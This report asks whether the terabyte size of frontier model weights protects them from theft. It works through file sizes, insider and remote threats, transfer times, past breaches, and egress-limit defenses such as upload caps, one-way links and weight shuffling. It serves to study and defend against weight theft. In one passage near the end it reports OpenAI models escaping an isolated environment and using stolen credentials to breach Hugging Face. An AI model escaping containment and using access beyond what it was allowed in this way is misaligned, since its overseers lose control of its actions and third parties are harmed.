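# Does the size of frontier model weights favor insider or remote theft?

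## How large are frontier model weights, and who could try to take them?

A large language model consists of a short program that multiplies and adds, and the numbers it multiplies by, which are called weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the program's output fits the training data. Engineers call each number a parameter and describe a model's size by its parameter count, which now exceeds a trillion for the largest models. Researchers have published the program's general design, but nearly everything a developer pays for when it trains a model ends up in the weights.

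Most leading developers keep the weights of their best models, the frontier models, private and sell access to them over the internet. A thief with a copy could run the model without the developer, so developers guard the weights closely. The files are unusually large for secrets, at least hundreds of gigabytes and often several terabytes. Some researchers argue that sending this much data over a network takes time and attracts notice, so a remote hacker may get caught before the copy is complete. If they are right, the likelier thieves are people with physical access to the machines or credentials for them, and developers should focus their defenses there.

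### What a thief would gain

Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's consent or knowledge. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, show that little else is needed. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven providers already offering it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own price.

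The hardware needed to run a frontier model can be fairly ordinary. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, and it runs on two desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each, without connecting to Meta's servers, according to *Meta představila Muse Spark Open* (2026), an article on Letem světem Applem, a Czech site about Apple products. Kimi K3 is more than three times as large and needs more powerful hardware. The only compatible machine listed in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's description on Hugging Face for Dell customers, is a server with NVIDIA's B300 chips. Most hobbyists couldn't run K3 on that hardware, but it is well within reach of a company, a state or a well-funded criminal group.

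A thief who copies a model's weights also escapes most of the developer's safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the protections on the company's stronger models: classifiers that screen requests in real time, later review of traffic, and manual vetting of users exempted from the classifiers. These all run on Anthropic's own service, so they would not protect a stolen copy. The copy would still be trained to refuse certain requests, but further training can weaken that habit. For national security customers, Anthropic itself makes versions of its Claude models that refuse less often. The loss of these safeguards may be why the company counts controls against weight theft among its protections against chemical and biological weapons.

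### How large the files are

Two quantities fix the size of the file. One is the parameter count. The other is the number of bits per parameter, meaning how many binary digits the developer uses to store each weight. Eight bits make a byte, so:

size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 1 trillion parameters fills 2 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits per parameter, 1 TB at 8 bits and 500 gigabytes (GB) at 4 bits. Developers commonly train at around 16 bits, then store the copy that answers customers at 8 or 4 bits, which saves memory with some loss of quality. One trillion parameters is a realistic size. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral, a French developer, put the weights of a model of about that size on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, in October 2026.

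Published file sizes fit the formula. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K2, has 1 trillion parameters, and its files total 958.52 GB (Willison, 2025, *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*), close to the 1 TB that 8 bits per parameter would give. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released nine months later, has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to DeepSeek. Its files are nevertheless smaller than K2's, at 865 GB (Willison, 2026, *DeepSeek V4*), or about 4.3 bits per parameter. V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks ("experts") and activates only a few of them for each piece of text. DeepSeek stores the experts at 4 bits and everything else at 8, according to NVIDIA's catalogue entry. The August 2026 release of the same model is similar, with 1.7 trillion parameters in 893 GB (Willison, 2026, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*).

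Kimi K3 is larger still, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Willison put its files at 1.56 TB. Moonshot AI trained the model to tolerate 4-bit storage and released it in that form. At exactly 4 bits per parameter, the files would total 1.4 TB. The actual files average nearer 4.5 bits, presumably because some parts keep a higher precision, as they do in DeepSeek's model. At 16 bits the same model would fill 5.6 TB, so a parameter count alone leaves the file size uncertain by a factor of four.

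Each of these models comes in multiple files. On its release page, DeepSeek splits V4-Pro's 865 GB of weights into roughly sixty files of 13.9 GB each. Anyone moving the whole model needs every file, but can move them separately and at different times.

Most developers that keep their weights private publish neither parameter counts nor file sizes, so there are only hints about the size of the models most worth stealing. The strongest comes from Anthropic, which mentions "multi-terabyte model weights" in its list of security controls but doesn't specify a model. If that means at least 2 TB, the weights would contain at least 1 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, 2 trillion at 8 bits, or 4 trillion at 4 bits.

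Outside estimates are similar. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg, Carrell, Henniger and colleagues (2026) assumed that a frontier model is about 1 TB, which they called a rough figure. A reader who commented on their article thought this was low and proposed 1 to 10 TB. The reader also said that Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, had given parameter counts of 3 trillion for Grok 3 and Grok 4 and 6 trillion for Grok 5. At 4 to 8 bits per parameter, those models would take up 1.5 to 3 TB and 3 to 6 TB respectively. The reader didn't link to any statement by Musk, so the counts are weak evidence by themselves. But K3's published count of 2.8 trillion makes 3 trillion plausible for a private model.

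Thieves who break into companies usually want much smaller things. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, written in 2024 for that AI safety organisation, set weights against two ordinary targets, the emails of dissidents and source code. Some arithmetic with assumed but plausible sizes gives the scale of the difference:

| What the thief takes | Assumed make-up | Size | Kimi K3 is larger by a factor of |
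|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | 1 million lines of 40 bytes | 40 MB | 39,000 |
| Emails, text only | 100,000 messages of 10 KB | 1 GB | 1,560 |
| Customer records | 10 million records of 1 KB | 10 GB | 156 |

Weights are also less useful in part than many other stolen files. A thief who takes a tenth of a customer database can sell that tenth, but model weights work as a set. How much a thief could shrink the weights file and still have something useful is a separate question.

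Size helps protect a model's full weights, but very little else that a developer owns is large enough to benefit. The code and notes that record how a company trained its model are small files. So are adapters (most commonly LoRA), which are sets of extra weights that specialize a larger model for one task or customer. Rinberg and colleagues put a typical adapter at 10 to 200 MB. When a customer runs a public model with a private adapter, a thief needs to take only the adapter.

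### The thief and the channel

Who steals the weights and how the data leaves are separate questions, though discussions of weight theft often merge them. Exfiltration means moving data, without permission, out of the place where its owner keeps it. Egress is a broader term for any data that leaves a protected network or data center, lawfully or not. Stolen data can leave over a network or on a physical object, such as a portable drive or a disk pulled from a server.

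A remote attacker has no authorized access and works only through the network. An insider has a job that gives them access to the developer's systems or buildings, whether they work for the developer or for a cloud or data-center company.

Anthropic sorts the attacks it defends against into six categories: endpoint compromise (such as taking over an employee's computer), supply chain attacks, physical attacks, compromise of cloud infrastructure, privilege escalation and data exfiltration. Most of these are ways to gain access, while the last is the removal of data. A theft over the network would normally involve gaining access and then exfiltrating the weights. A physical attack can accomplish both at once, which is one reason it is treated separately.

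Remote attackers often use the network and insiders often use a drive, but there are important exceptions. An employee who can read the weights from a desk in another city is an insider whose only channel is the network. A remote attacker who steals an employee's login gains that employee's access rights but is not an insider, and still has to move the data out over the network. A burglar who breaks into a data center is an outsider who uses the physical channel, and fits neither definition. A foreign intelligence service may recruit a staff member to take the weights from inside the building on its behalf. Anthropic names "insider compromise" among the methods of state-sponsored programs, and says that its current protections do not aim to stop such programs.

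Insiders are not all alike either, and three kinds will matter most.

The first is a developer's employee with privileged access, which means account rights to read the weights or to change the systems that guard them. Some engineers need these rights to train a model or keep it running. Anthropic calls such people "sophisticated insiders". Its definition covers anyone who has persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request access for a limited time, and does not mention skill. The company places them outside the scope of the protections it applies to its strongest models. It says that defending against them, and against the most capable states, would take more investment in security than it has yet made. This suggests that an employee with privileged access is hard to stop whatever the size of the file.

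A data-center technician is in nearly the opposite position. Technicians who swap failed parts and run cables have physical access to the machines or drives that hold the weights, but may have no account on those machines. Whether a technician could read a drive after taking it depends on how the developer has stored the data.

The third is an administrator at a cloud provider. Anthropic sells Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model as of its February 2026 report, directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When such a service runs the model on the cloud company's own machines, that company's administrators manage systems that hold a copy of the weights. Each additional place where the model is served adds copies, because each inference server (a machine that runs the model to answer users) or group of servers needs the weights. Training adds more, since developers save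 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at successive stages. A developer can limit which of its own staff may open these files, but it has a say in a cloud provider's hiring and access rules only as far as the contract allows.

The argument from size is that large weights are harder to steal over a network but not harder to carry out on a physical device. A remote thief has to send every byte through a connection that the defender can monitor and slow down. A portable drive is as easy to carry full as empty, though filling it also takes time. Anthropic relies on the network part of this argument when it limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems, to make the theft of such large files "more time-consuming and detectable". Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, expected that even if a limit on uploads worked as he hoped, an attacker could still enter the data center and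 take the weights out on a thumb drive, so he wanted guards to search everyone who leaves.

Going from a conclusion about channels to one about people requires assuming that insiders can use the physical channel and remote attackers cannot. This is clearly true of the technician. It is much less clear for the engineer with a privileged account, who may never have seen the building that houses the servers and may have to send the weights out over the same network connection as a remote attacker.

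## Does size by itself stop a thief?

Large weights take time to send over a network, whether the thief is an outsider or an engineer working from another city. Researchers often count this delay as an advantage for the defender. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), a paper on detecting weights smuggled out through a model's own traffic, lists their size as one of the defender's two main advantages, along with the predictability of the model's work. But the paper assumes that the thief has taken over an inference server and has no other way out, which excludes routes such as a developer's laptop. Size delays a thief much less on an open connection with no limit on outgoing traffic.

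### How long the copy takes

The wait follows from the size of the file and the speed of the connection:

time in seconds = size in bytes × 8 ÷ speed in bits per second

The 8 is there because engineers measure files in bytes and connections in bits. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so a connection of 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second needs 8,000 seconds to carry it, or about 2.2 hours. Other speeds scale in proportion:

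| Connection speed | 1 TB | 5 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 4.6 days |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 67 minutes |
| 100 Gbit/s | 80 seconds | 6.7 minutes |

Rinberg and colleagues used 1 TB as a rough size for a frontier model, and 5 TB represents larger private models. Kimi K3's 1.56 TB would take 35 hours to copy at 100 Mbit/s and 21 minutes at 10 Gbit/s. These times assume the copy runs at the full advertised speed. In practice, it can take longer because other traffic shares the connection and the disks or the receiving end may not keep up.

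Which row applies depends on where the weights are. Google rents out virtual machines, which are shares of a physical server that behave like separate computers. *Announcing higher VM-to-internet throughput for several Compute Engine families* (Kelkar, 2023) covers four families of these machines. It lists the top speed at which one machine could send data to the internet as 7 Gbit/s by default and 25 Gbit/s with a paid upgrade. At the default speed, 1 TB takes 19 minutes and 5 TB takes 95. With the upgrade, they take about 5 and 27 minutes. The top speed of a single rented machine is therefore near or above the 10 Gbit/s row.

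A whole data center has far more capacity. *International Internet Bandwidth Now Totals 2,259 Tbps*, from the market research firm TeleGeography, reports that most of the ports networks worldwide now require run at 100 Gbit/s, and that demand for 400 Gbit/s ports is growing fast in Europe and the United States. DE-CIX (2026), which operates exchanges where networks hand traffic to one another, announced in May 2026 the first 800 Gbit/s port at any exchange and a 120% rise in its 400 Gbit/s ports. These port sizes don't show how much any particular AI data center can send, because a large site may have many ports and a small one may share a port with its neighbors. Still, they suggest that a modern site's capacity is likely in the bottom row of the table or beyond it.

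This capacity is also cheap. Data centers pay other networks for IP transit, which carries their traffic to the rest of the internet. The lowest price on a 100 Gbit/s port was $0.03 per Mbit/s per month in the second quarter of 2026, according to TeleGeography's *IP Transit Pricing in 2026* (2026). At that price, the full port costs $3,000 a month and could carry about 32,000 TB, or around nine cents per terabyte. Few ports run at full capacity, and most cities have higher prices. Even so, an operator has little financial reason to put a data center on a narrow connection, so a narrow connection is probably deliberate.

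Size does slow down theft over a home internet connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* puts the typical upload speed of a consumer connection at around 60 Mbit/s. At that speed, uploading the weights from an employee's house would take 37 hours for 1 TB and nearly eight days for 5 TB. The thief would first have to get the weights to the house.

A slow transfer protects the weights only if the defender notices the copying and stops it before it finishes. If a security team needs 24 hours to do both, a 1 TB file is protected only when the connection is slower than 93 Mbit/s, about one seventy-fifth of the default for a single Google machine. For a 5 TB file, the threshold is 463 Mbit/s. If the team needs only an hour, the thresholds rise to 2.2 Gbit/s and 11 Gbit/s. Even 11 Gbit/s is well below the speed of one common data-center port.

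An egress limit is meant to impose such a threshold or a stricter one. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that language models produce, gives the example that if only 10 GB leaves a data center, a thief cannot have taken more than 10 GB, however the attack worked. Without a limit, a 10 Gbit/s connection can carry 10 GB in eight seconds and 108 TB in a day.

### Large thefts on record

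The arithmetic leaves out interruptions: someone might notice the traffic, the connection might fail, or the thief might lose access partway through. Past thefts of large data sets give some idea of how often such interruptions save the victim. The reported volumes vary widely in reliability, because regulators and prosecutors have backed some of the figures, while others rest only on the thieves' claims.

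The best-documented case is Capita, a British outsourcing company where an employee unintentionally downloaded a malicious file on 22 March 2023. A high-priority security alert went off within ten minutes, but Capita took 58 hours to quarantine the device, according to the UK data protection regulator's announcement, ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025). By then the hacker had already moved beyond that device. Clifford Chance's *ICO fines Capita for UK GDPR infringements following March 2023* (2025), a law firm's summary of the decision, adds that the hacker gained administrator rights in less than five hours. Between 29 and 30 March the hacker copied out 974.84 GB, almost exactly the size of Kimi K2. Capita became aware of the attack on 31 March, when the hacker launched ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) and reset every user's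 password.

Capita's staff took 58 hours to isolate one computer after a correct, urgent alert. In that time, even a 100 Mbit/s connection can carry 2.6 TB, about a terabyte more than Kimi K3's weights. AI developers presumably employ better security teams, which would be faster, but at 10 Gbit/s they would have to respond within 21 minutes, day or night.

In a second theft, Ryan Mitchell Kramer took about 1.1 TB from thousands of Disney's channels on Slack, a workplace messaging service, "in or around May 2024", according to the plea agreement quoted in Digitpatrox's *Hacker ‘NullBulge’ pleads guilty to stealing Disney’s Slack data*. The U.S. Attorney's Office said in *Santa Clarita Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Hacking Disney Employee's Computer* that he hacked an employee's personal computer, obtained login details from it and used them to download confidential data through the employee's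 Slack account. He got in with a malicious extension for a popular AI image tool, according to 404 Media's *Man Who Hacked Disney With Malicious AI Tool Pleads Guilty*. Nobody has published how many days the download lasted, but spread over the whole month it would have averaged only about 3 Mbit/s.

Kramer contacted the employee in July 2024, threatening to release the data. When the employee did not reply, he published it on 12 July, prosecutors told the Miami Herald. None of these accounts mentions anyone at Disney noticing the download in the weeks before he published the data.

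The only figure for how much data was stolen from the chipmaker Nvidia comes from the thieves. A group called Lapsus$ claimed in early 2022 to have taken 1 TB, and the first batch it published was 19 GB, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Nvidia confirms data was stolen in hack*. Nvidia confirmed that the intruder took employee credentials and some proprietary information, and Cybersecurity Dive (2022) reported that the company discovered the incident on 23 February. Nvidia did not say how it discovered the incident, how long the copying lasted, or how much data was taken. The published batch is under 2% of the claimed total, so it confirms that a theft happened but is weak evidence of its scale.

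This gap is wider at Sony Pictures. Its staff learned of the theft on 24 November 2014 from a message the hackers sent them, and internal analysis then indicated that the intrusion might have been going on for more than a year, according to EBSCO's *Sony Pictures Entertainment data breach 2014*. U.S. investigators estimated that the hackers spent two months or more copying files. The hackers claimed to have taken 100 TB, but the data they had published by early December came to a little over 40 GB, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Trove of Sony financial data, passwords, movies leaked online* (2014) reported. They also claimed "over a dozen terabytes", roughly an eighth as much, in an email exchange described in Flashpoint's *A Breakdown and Analysis of the December 2014 Sony Hack*. Either amount would hold several frontier models, but the public evidence supports only a small fraction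 of it.

The FBI suffered the most prominent recent theft. Greig (2026), in *FBI investigating alleged ShinyHunters breach of its jobs site*, reported that a criminal group called ShinyHunters defaced the site on 22 September 2026 and announced that it had stolen personnel data. The group claimed to have taken 2 to 3 TB, according to CBS News' *Cybercriminal group claims it stole FBI personnel and applicant data*. Outside experts were cautious at first, and one quoted in SC Media's *FBI probes ShinyHunters claims of massive agent data theft* noted that the group's sample didn't establish where the records came from or when they were obtained.

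The evidence has improved since then. A week after the announcement, McLaughlin (2026), in *FBI says it's addressing massive data breach, vows to go after hackers*, said on NPR that she was hearing the thieves had taken several terabytes of text files, including promotion records and medical information. In October the FBI's cyber chief blamed a contractor that had failed to install a security patch, according to a Reuters report relayed by Raj (2026) in *FBI removes Accenture contractor after breach exposes employee data*. The FBI did not disclose how much data the intruders had reached or whether they had copied all of it. The breach is therefore acknowledged, but the volume of 2 to 3 TB remains a claim, and one reporter's sources support its order of magnitude. The figure is better supported than Sony's 100 TB but less well supported than Capita's 975 GB.

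Two other claims from 2026 are much larger. ShinyHunters said it had taken at least 700 TB, and perhaps a full petabyte (1,000 TB), from Telus Digital, part of a Canadian telecommunications company. Telus disclosed the intrusion on 12 March but has not confirmed a volume, according to ThaiCERT's *ShinyHunters Claims Theft of Up to 1 Petabyte of Data from Telus* (2026). TechRadar's *Telus Digital confirms breach* reports an attempt to extort $65 million, which gives the thieves a reason to exaggerate. The FBI warned in May 2026 that people using the ShinyHunters name may exaggerate their access, a description the group angrily disputes.

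The largest claimed theft is from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, China, which serves more than 6,000 clients. Yee's *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers*, published by CNN, reports that a hacker allegedly took more than 10 petabytes. Experts who had spoken to the hacker and looked at samples thought the copying had gone undetected for months, according to Egypt Independent's version of the report. The hacker posted a sample on Telegram on 6 February 2026. VPN Central's *Hackers claim to have stolen 10 petabytes of data* gives the duration as about six months, based on the attacker's account, and notes that no independent public audit has verified the full amount.

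### How fast the thieves had to work

For three of these thefts, we have the volume and some idea of the copying time, so we can calculate an average speed. The last column of the table shows how long copying Kimi K3 would take at that speed. The Sony rows assume the copying took exactly two months, so they overstate the speed if it took longer. The Capita row assumes it took the full two days, so it understates the speed if the hacker finished early.

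| Theft | Volume | Time spent copying | Average speed | Time to copy 1.56 TB at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capita (regulator's figure) | 975 GB | 2 days | 45 Mbit/s | 3.2 days |
| Sony (thieves' lower claim) | 12 TB | 2 months | 19 Mbit/s | 7.8 days |
| Sony (thieves' higher claim) | 100 TB | 2 months | 154 Mbit/s | 22 hours |
| Tianjin (thief's claim) | 10 PB | 6 months | 5.1 Gbit/s | 41 minutes |

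None of these speeds is remarkable. Capita's hacker may have averaged less than an ordinary household can upload. Even the Tianjin theft, as claimed, would have needed less than the default speed of one rented Google machine, sustained for half a year. The claim may still be false, but the transfer speed it implies is not a reason to dismiss it.

The speeds also suggest that thieves who have months to work do not need a fast connection. At the average speed in the Capita breach, copying a 5 TB model would take a little over ten days. That is a long time to go unnoticed inside a developer's systems, but the intruders at Sony apparently stayed for at least two months.

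In most of these cases the thieves gave themselves away. Capita's hacker launched ransomware, Kramer wrote to his victim, the groups behind the Sony and FBI thefts announced what they had done, and the Tianjin hacker advertised the data. Nvidia may be an exception, since it found the intrusion before the leaks began, but it has not said how. Capita's early alert concerned the malicious file and came a week before any bulk copying. No company is publicly known to have caught the theft by noticing how much data was leaving. Some may have noticed the traffic without saying so, as companies seldom publish details of their monitoring. But if large transfers reliably gave thieves away, at least one of these victims would probably have stopped the copying partway and said so.

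Past thefts and the transfer-time arithmetic both suggest that size alone does not stop a thief from taking a file of about 1 TB. Capita and Disney each lost about that much, and neither figure relies on a thief's claim. The evidence for 5 TB is weaker. The FBI theft comes closest, at 2 to 3 TB, and the public evidence for anything larger consists of claims by people with a motive to inflate them. Still, the arithmetic gives no reason to expect a barrier between 1 and 5 TB, since the larger file only takes five times as long to transfer.

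### What the record leaves out

These cases show that terabyte thefts can succeed, but not how often. Most became public because the thieves wanted money or attention. A foreign intelligence service that copied a model's weights would want neither, and would have good reason to keep quiet so that it could come back for the next model. Successful thefts of this kind are missing from the record. Many failures are missing too, because a company that cuts off an intruder after 50 GB may have little to report, or may report a small breach that nobody connects with an attempt at a large one. Nobody knows whether more successes or more failures are missing.

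The thieves could also stop at any point, whereas a model's weights could lose most of their value if the set is incomplete. It is unclear whether the Capita hacker took everything available or only what two days allowed. The theft of 975 GB from Capita is therefore good evidence that a thief can remove that much data, but weaker evidence that a thief can count on getting all of a file that size.

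The victims were not AI developers, either. Attackers got into the FBI's jobs site through a missing patch and into Disney through one employee's stolen login. Developers that take weight theft seriously presumably make the weights harder to reach than a company's chat archive. That would make a theft less likely to begin, but would not slow the copying once someone got in.

None of the published accounts mentions a limit on outgoing data at any of the seven organizations, so these cases provide no evidence of how well one would have worked. A limit on Disney's own network might have made no difference, because the files were on Slack's servers and Kramer downloaded them from there with a valid login, as any employee could from home. The FBI data seems to have been in a similar position, since the hackers said they had reached a government cloud hosted by Amazon. If a developer's models run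 on several companies' clouds, a limit at its own data center covers only the copies kept there.

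## How does a limit on outgoing traffic turn size into a defense?

An egress limit is an enforced ceiling on how much data can leave a network or data center in a given time. It does little to protect ordinary secrets, which are small compared with legitimate traffic. A company that legitimately sends out 100 GB of data a day cannot set a ceiling that allows this but blocks another 1 GB of stolen emails. Model weights, by contrast, are large compared with legitimate traffic. A 500-word chatbot answer takes up about 3 KB, so 1 TB of weights is the size of about 330 million answers. A ceiling can therefore let a great many answers out and still delay the theft of a full copy of the weights for days or longer.

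### Greenblatt's proposal

Ryan Greenblatt worked the idea out in his 2024 post for Redwood Research, though he expected that specialists already knew the general approach. His version goes roughly as follows:

1. The developer puts the weights, and the servers that run the model, in an inner data center. An outer data center deals with customers and holds no copy of the weights.
2. The outer data center passes each customer's question inward. The inner servers write the answer, compress it and send it back. They don't need to return the question, because the outer data center already has it.
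3. The developer measures everything that leaves the inner data center and caps it.
4. An attacker who takes over every server in the inner data center can send out anything they like, but only as much as the cap allows.

Most defenses fail once the attacker controls the machine they run on, but a limit on outgoing traffic works even if the attacker controls every server that holds the weights, provided the attacker can't tamper with the limit itself.

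If outgoing traffic is limited to 100 GB a day, copying out 1 TB of weights takes at least ten days. Kimi K3's 1.56 TB would take nearly 16 days, and a 5 TB model would take 50. Without the limit, a 10 Gbit/s connection could carry the 1 TB file in 13 minutes.

The ten-day figure assumes that the thief uses the whole allowance and customers get no answers, which someone would surely notice. Roy Rinberg, who has co-written several works on protecting weights, suggests dividing the time by the share of traffic a thief could plausibly take over. A thief who took over a tenth of the traffic would need 100 days.

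Greenblatt also considered a stronger version, which caps the total amount of data that leaves over the model's working life. If all the answers a model ever gives add up to less data than its weights, the developer can set the cap below the size of the weights, and a thief could never finish the copy. Whether this is possible depends on how much text customers need and how well it compresses.

Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that his proposal could cheaply force attackers to break the data center's physical security to get the weights. He gave about a 60% chance that compressing answers and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defense, even without a strong guarantee. These are rough guesses. He says he is not a security expert, and no expert had reviewed the post, although he had spent 30 to 50 hours thinking about the topic and had discussed the idea with some experts.

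A cap on traffic also does not stop an attacker who controls the inner servers from running the model there for their own purposes, without the developer's monitoring. Greenblatt thought this was probably much less bad than losing the weights, but still a potentially huge problem. One difference is that the developer can end the misuse by regaining control of its servers, but it cannot recall a stolen copy.

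### How quickly the defender has to act

A daily cap, like a slow connection, protects the full file only if the defender stops the copying in time:

daily cap < size of the weights ÷ days until the defender stops the copying

The days count from the start of the copying, so they include the time before anyone notices it. Here are the highest caps that would work for different delays:

| Time until the defender stops the copying | Highest daily cap for 1 TB | Highest daily cap for 5 TB |
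|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 24 TB | 120 TB |
| 58 hours | 414 GB | 2.1 TB |
| 60 days | 17 GB | 83 GB |
| 2 years | 1.4 GB | 6.8 GB |

The middle rows use Capita's response time and investigators' estimate of the minimum time the copying took at Sony Pictures. With a cap of 100 GB a day, a thief could take about 240 GB, a quarter of a 1 TB model, during a delay like Capita's, and 6 TB, enough for six copies, during one like Sony's. A developer therefore can't judge whether 100 GB a day is strict without knowing how fast its own security team works.

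Rinberg makes a similar point by sorting thefts by speed. A fast theft finishes before anyone can intervene. An intermediate theft takes days or weeks, which gives people time to respond. A slow theft takes so long, perhaps two years, that the developer's newer models are meaningfully different by the time it ends, and the stolen model no longer matters. In his view, an egress limit is meant to turn fast thefts into intermediate ones, and monitoring and incident response then have to detect and stop the theft.

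His example of a fast theft is an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and leaks one ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For a 1 TB model, each server would send only 100 MB, which takes less than a second at 1 Gbit/s. The developer therefore has to apply the limit to the data center as a whole. If each of the 10,000 servers had its own cap of 100 GB a day, together they could send 1,000 TB a day, or a thousand copies of the model.

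A cap could also make theft slow without monitoring, but it would have to be very low. The cap in the last row of the table is 1.4 GB a day for a 1 TB model, or about 450,000 answers of 3 KB each. That might be enough for a model that only the developer's own staff use, but it is probably far too little for a popular public service.

Whether a stolen model still matters after two years also depends on who stole it. A rival company would gain little from a model that old, but a group seeking help with chemical or biological weapons might still benefit, since the model would be as capable as when the copying began. By then, though, openly available models may offer the same help.

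Slowing the copy down also gives the defender time to change the file during the theft. The order of the individual units ("neurons") in a layer of a language model is arbitrary, so the developer can shuffle them without changing the model's answers, as long as it reorders the connected weights to match. Greenblatt suggested doing this regularly. Pieces copied before and after a shuffle would not fit together, so the thief would have to either undo each shuffle inside the developer's systems, which might be hard to do unnoticed, or use much more upload capacity. He noted that shuffling is very fast, but he did not report a test of how much it would hinder a thief. An hourly shuffle would usually come too late to interrupt a 13-minute theft, while a daily shuffle would interrupt a ten-day theft nine or ten times.

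### Software limits and hardware limits

The simplest way to enforce a cap is with a program on the device that connects the data center to the outside. The program counts outgoing bytes and blocks traffic once the total reaches the limit. Rinberg thinks this should take fewer than 200 lines of code, few enough for engineers to check thoroughly. The program can also let traffic rise in busy hours, as long as the total for the day stays under the cap.

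Anyone who gains administrator rights over a device can change its software cap. AI systems can now find ways around such defenses too. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI models that were trying to solve a cybersecurity benchmark escaped an isolated internal environment and found a path to the open internet. They then used stolen credentials and previously unknown vulnerabilities to reach Hugging Face's production systems. The environment was meant to isolate them completely, which is a stricter requirement than a cap on volume, but a cap that exists only in software is open to the same kinds of attack.

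A hardware limit is a connection that physically cannot send data above a certain speed. A link that runs at 10 Mbit/s, the speed of early office networks, can carry at most 108 GB a day, close to the cap in the worked example. No password can raise that limit, so to send more, someone would have to go to the building and replace the equipment, or find a second connection. Greenblatt wanted the upload cables to be physically unable to send the full weights quickly, so that the delay would remain even if monitoring and the other restrictions failed.

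A remote attacker who has taken over the developer's network can probably lift a software limit on outgoing traffic eventually, but cannot lift a hardware one. A technician who works in the building may be able to bypass either.

A link whose hardware limits its speed can't save unused capacity for later, so the developer has to make it fast enough for the busiest hour, and a thief can use the spare capacity at night. If peak traffic is three times the average, a link built for the peak can carry three times as much as customers use in a day, which leaves two thirds of its capacity for a thief. A software counter can deny the thief most of that capacity by capping the daily total. The two methods work well together because the software can set a tight cap and the hardware a looser one that holds if the software fails.

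Greenblatt also proposed putting several separate meters on the same cable. Data centers send data through optical fiber as pulses of light, and a splitter can send a copy of the light to each meter. An attacker would have to deceive every meter to hide a large upload. Greenblatt suggested making some of the meters with an unusual manufacturing process, in case a supplier had planted a backdoor. He also suggested keeping them off the internet, with a screen that staff read in person. The meters would give the defender a count that an attacker on the network can't easily alter, which shortens the time until someone responds, but they wouldn't block the upload themselves.

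A third proposal is to make most of the cables into the inner data center physically able to carry data only inward, since far more data may need to enter than leave. The developer would then have fewer cables on which to meter and slow outgoing traffic. Greenblatt wasn't sure how easy this would be, but manufacturers already sell one-way links, known as data diodes, to operators of sensitive networks.

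These methods count the data in messages, but the timing of a message can also carry information. Greenblatt thought a developer could keep this leakage negligible, though possibly only if the attacker has not taken over the computers that operate the cable. This guarantee is weaker than the rest of his scheme offers because it again depends on keeping certain machines secure.

### Where to put the boundary

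The limit works best when little legitimate data counts against it. Many services combine text with images or audio, which are much larger. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) suggests physically separating the servers that run the language model from those that assemble the final response. The limit would then apply only to the language model's output, so images and audio would not use it up. The paper warns that theft could become "far easier" without such limits.

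The developer's own researchers can use a lot of capacity too, because they may run the model on huge amounts of data. Greenblatt would give them servers in an intermediate data center next to the inner one, with its own restrictions on uploads, so much of their work would never have to leave the local network.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* recommends limits on outgoing traffic alongside its own detection method, plus a rule that every message leaving an inference server must match an incoming request. Under that rule, a compromised server could not start sending files on its own. The attacker would need a steady supply of outside requests, which would leave a trail of customer accounts that the developer can check.

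A developer with several models can also give each a different cap. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes the strictest limits for the most capable models, but notes that this helps only if risk rises with capability. If every model above a certain size is extremely dangerous, all of them need the strictest limit, and different caps may add nothing.

### What developers have adopted

Anthropic has limited outgoing traffic since at least May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic says many of its new security measures follow practices that other security-conscious organizations already use, but it calls the bandwidth controls "experimental".

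The report gives three reasons for the controls. First, Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems before it could limit the flow, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Even a generous limit can bring that benefit. Second, the limit should eventually make it very difficult to copy the weights before someone detects the attempt, even for an attacker who has compromised much else. Anthropic expected to get there "over time", which implies that its limits in May 2025 were not yet low enough. Third, the controls help the company prepare in case it may have to move its weights to air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside.

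According to Anthropic's announcement of the protections, security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is copying the weights. The limit makes it more likely that they will do so in time, because a thief who stays under it has to keep sending for longer. In Rinberg's terms, Anthropic is trying to make theft intermediate, so that its staff or systems can interrupt it.

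Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists egress controls first among ten notable measures for protecting weights. The company no longer called them preliminary, though it may have left the word out because the list was short. It described them as "network-level restrictions", without specifying whether software or hardware enforces them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* credits Anthropic with using egress limits to provide "strong guarantees", but Anthropic itself claims only that the limits make theft slower and easier to detect.

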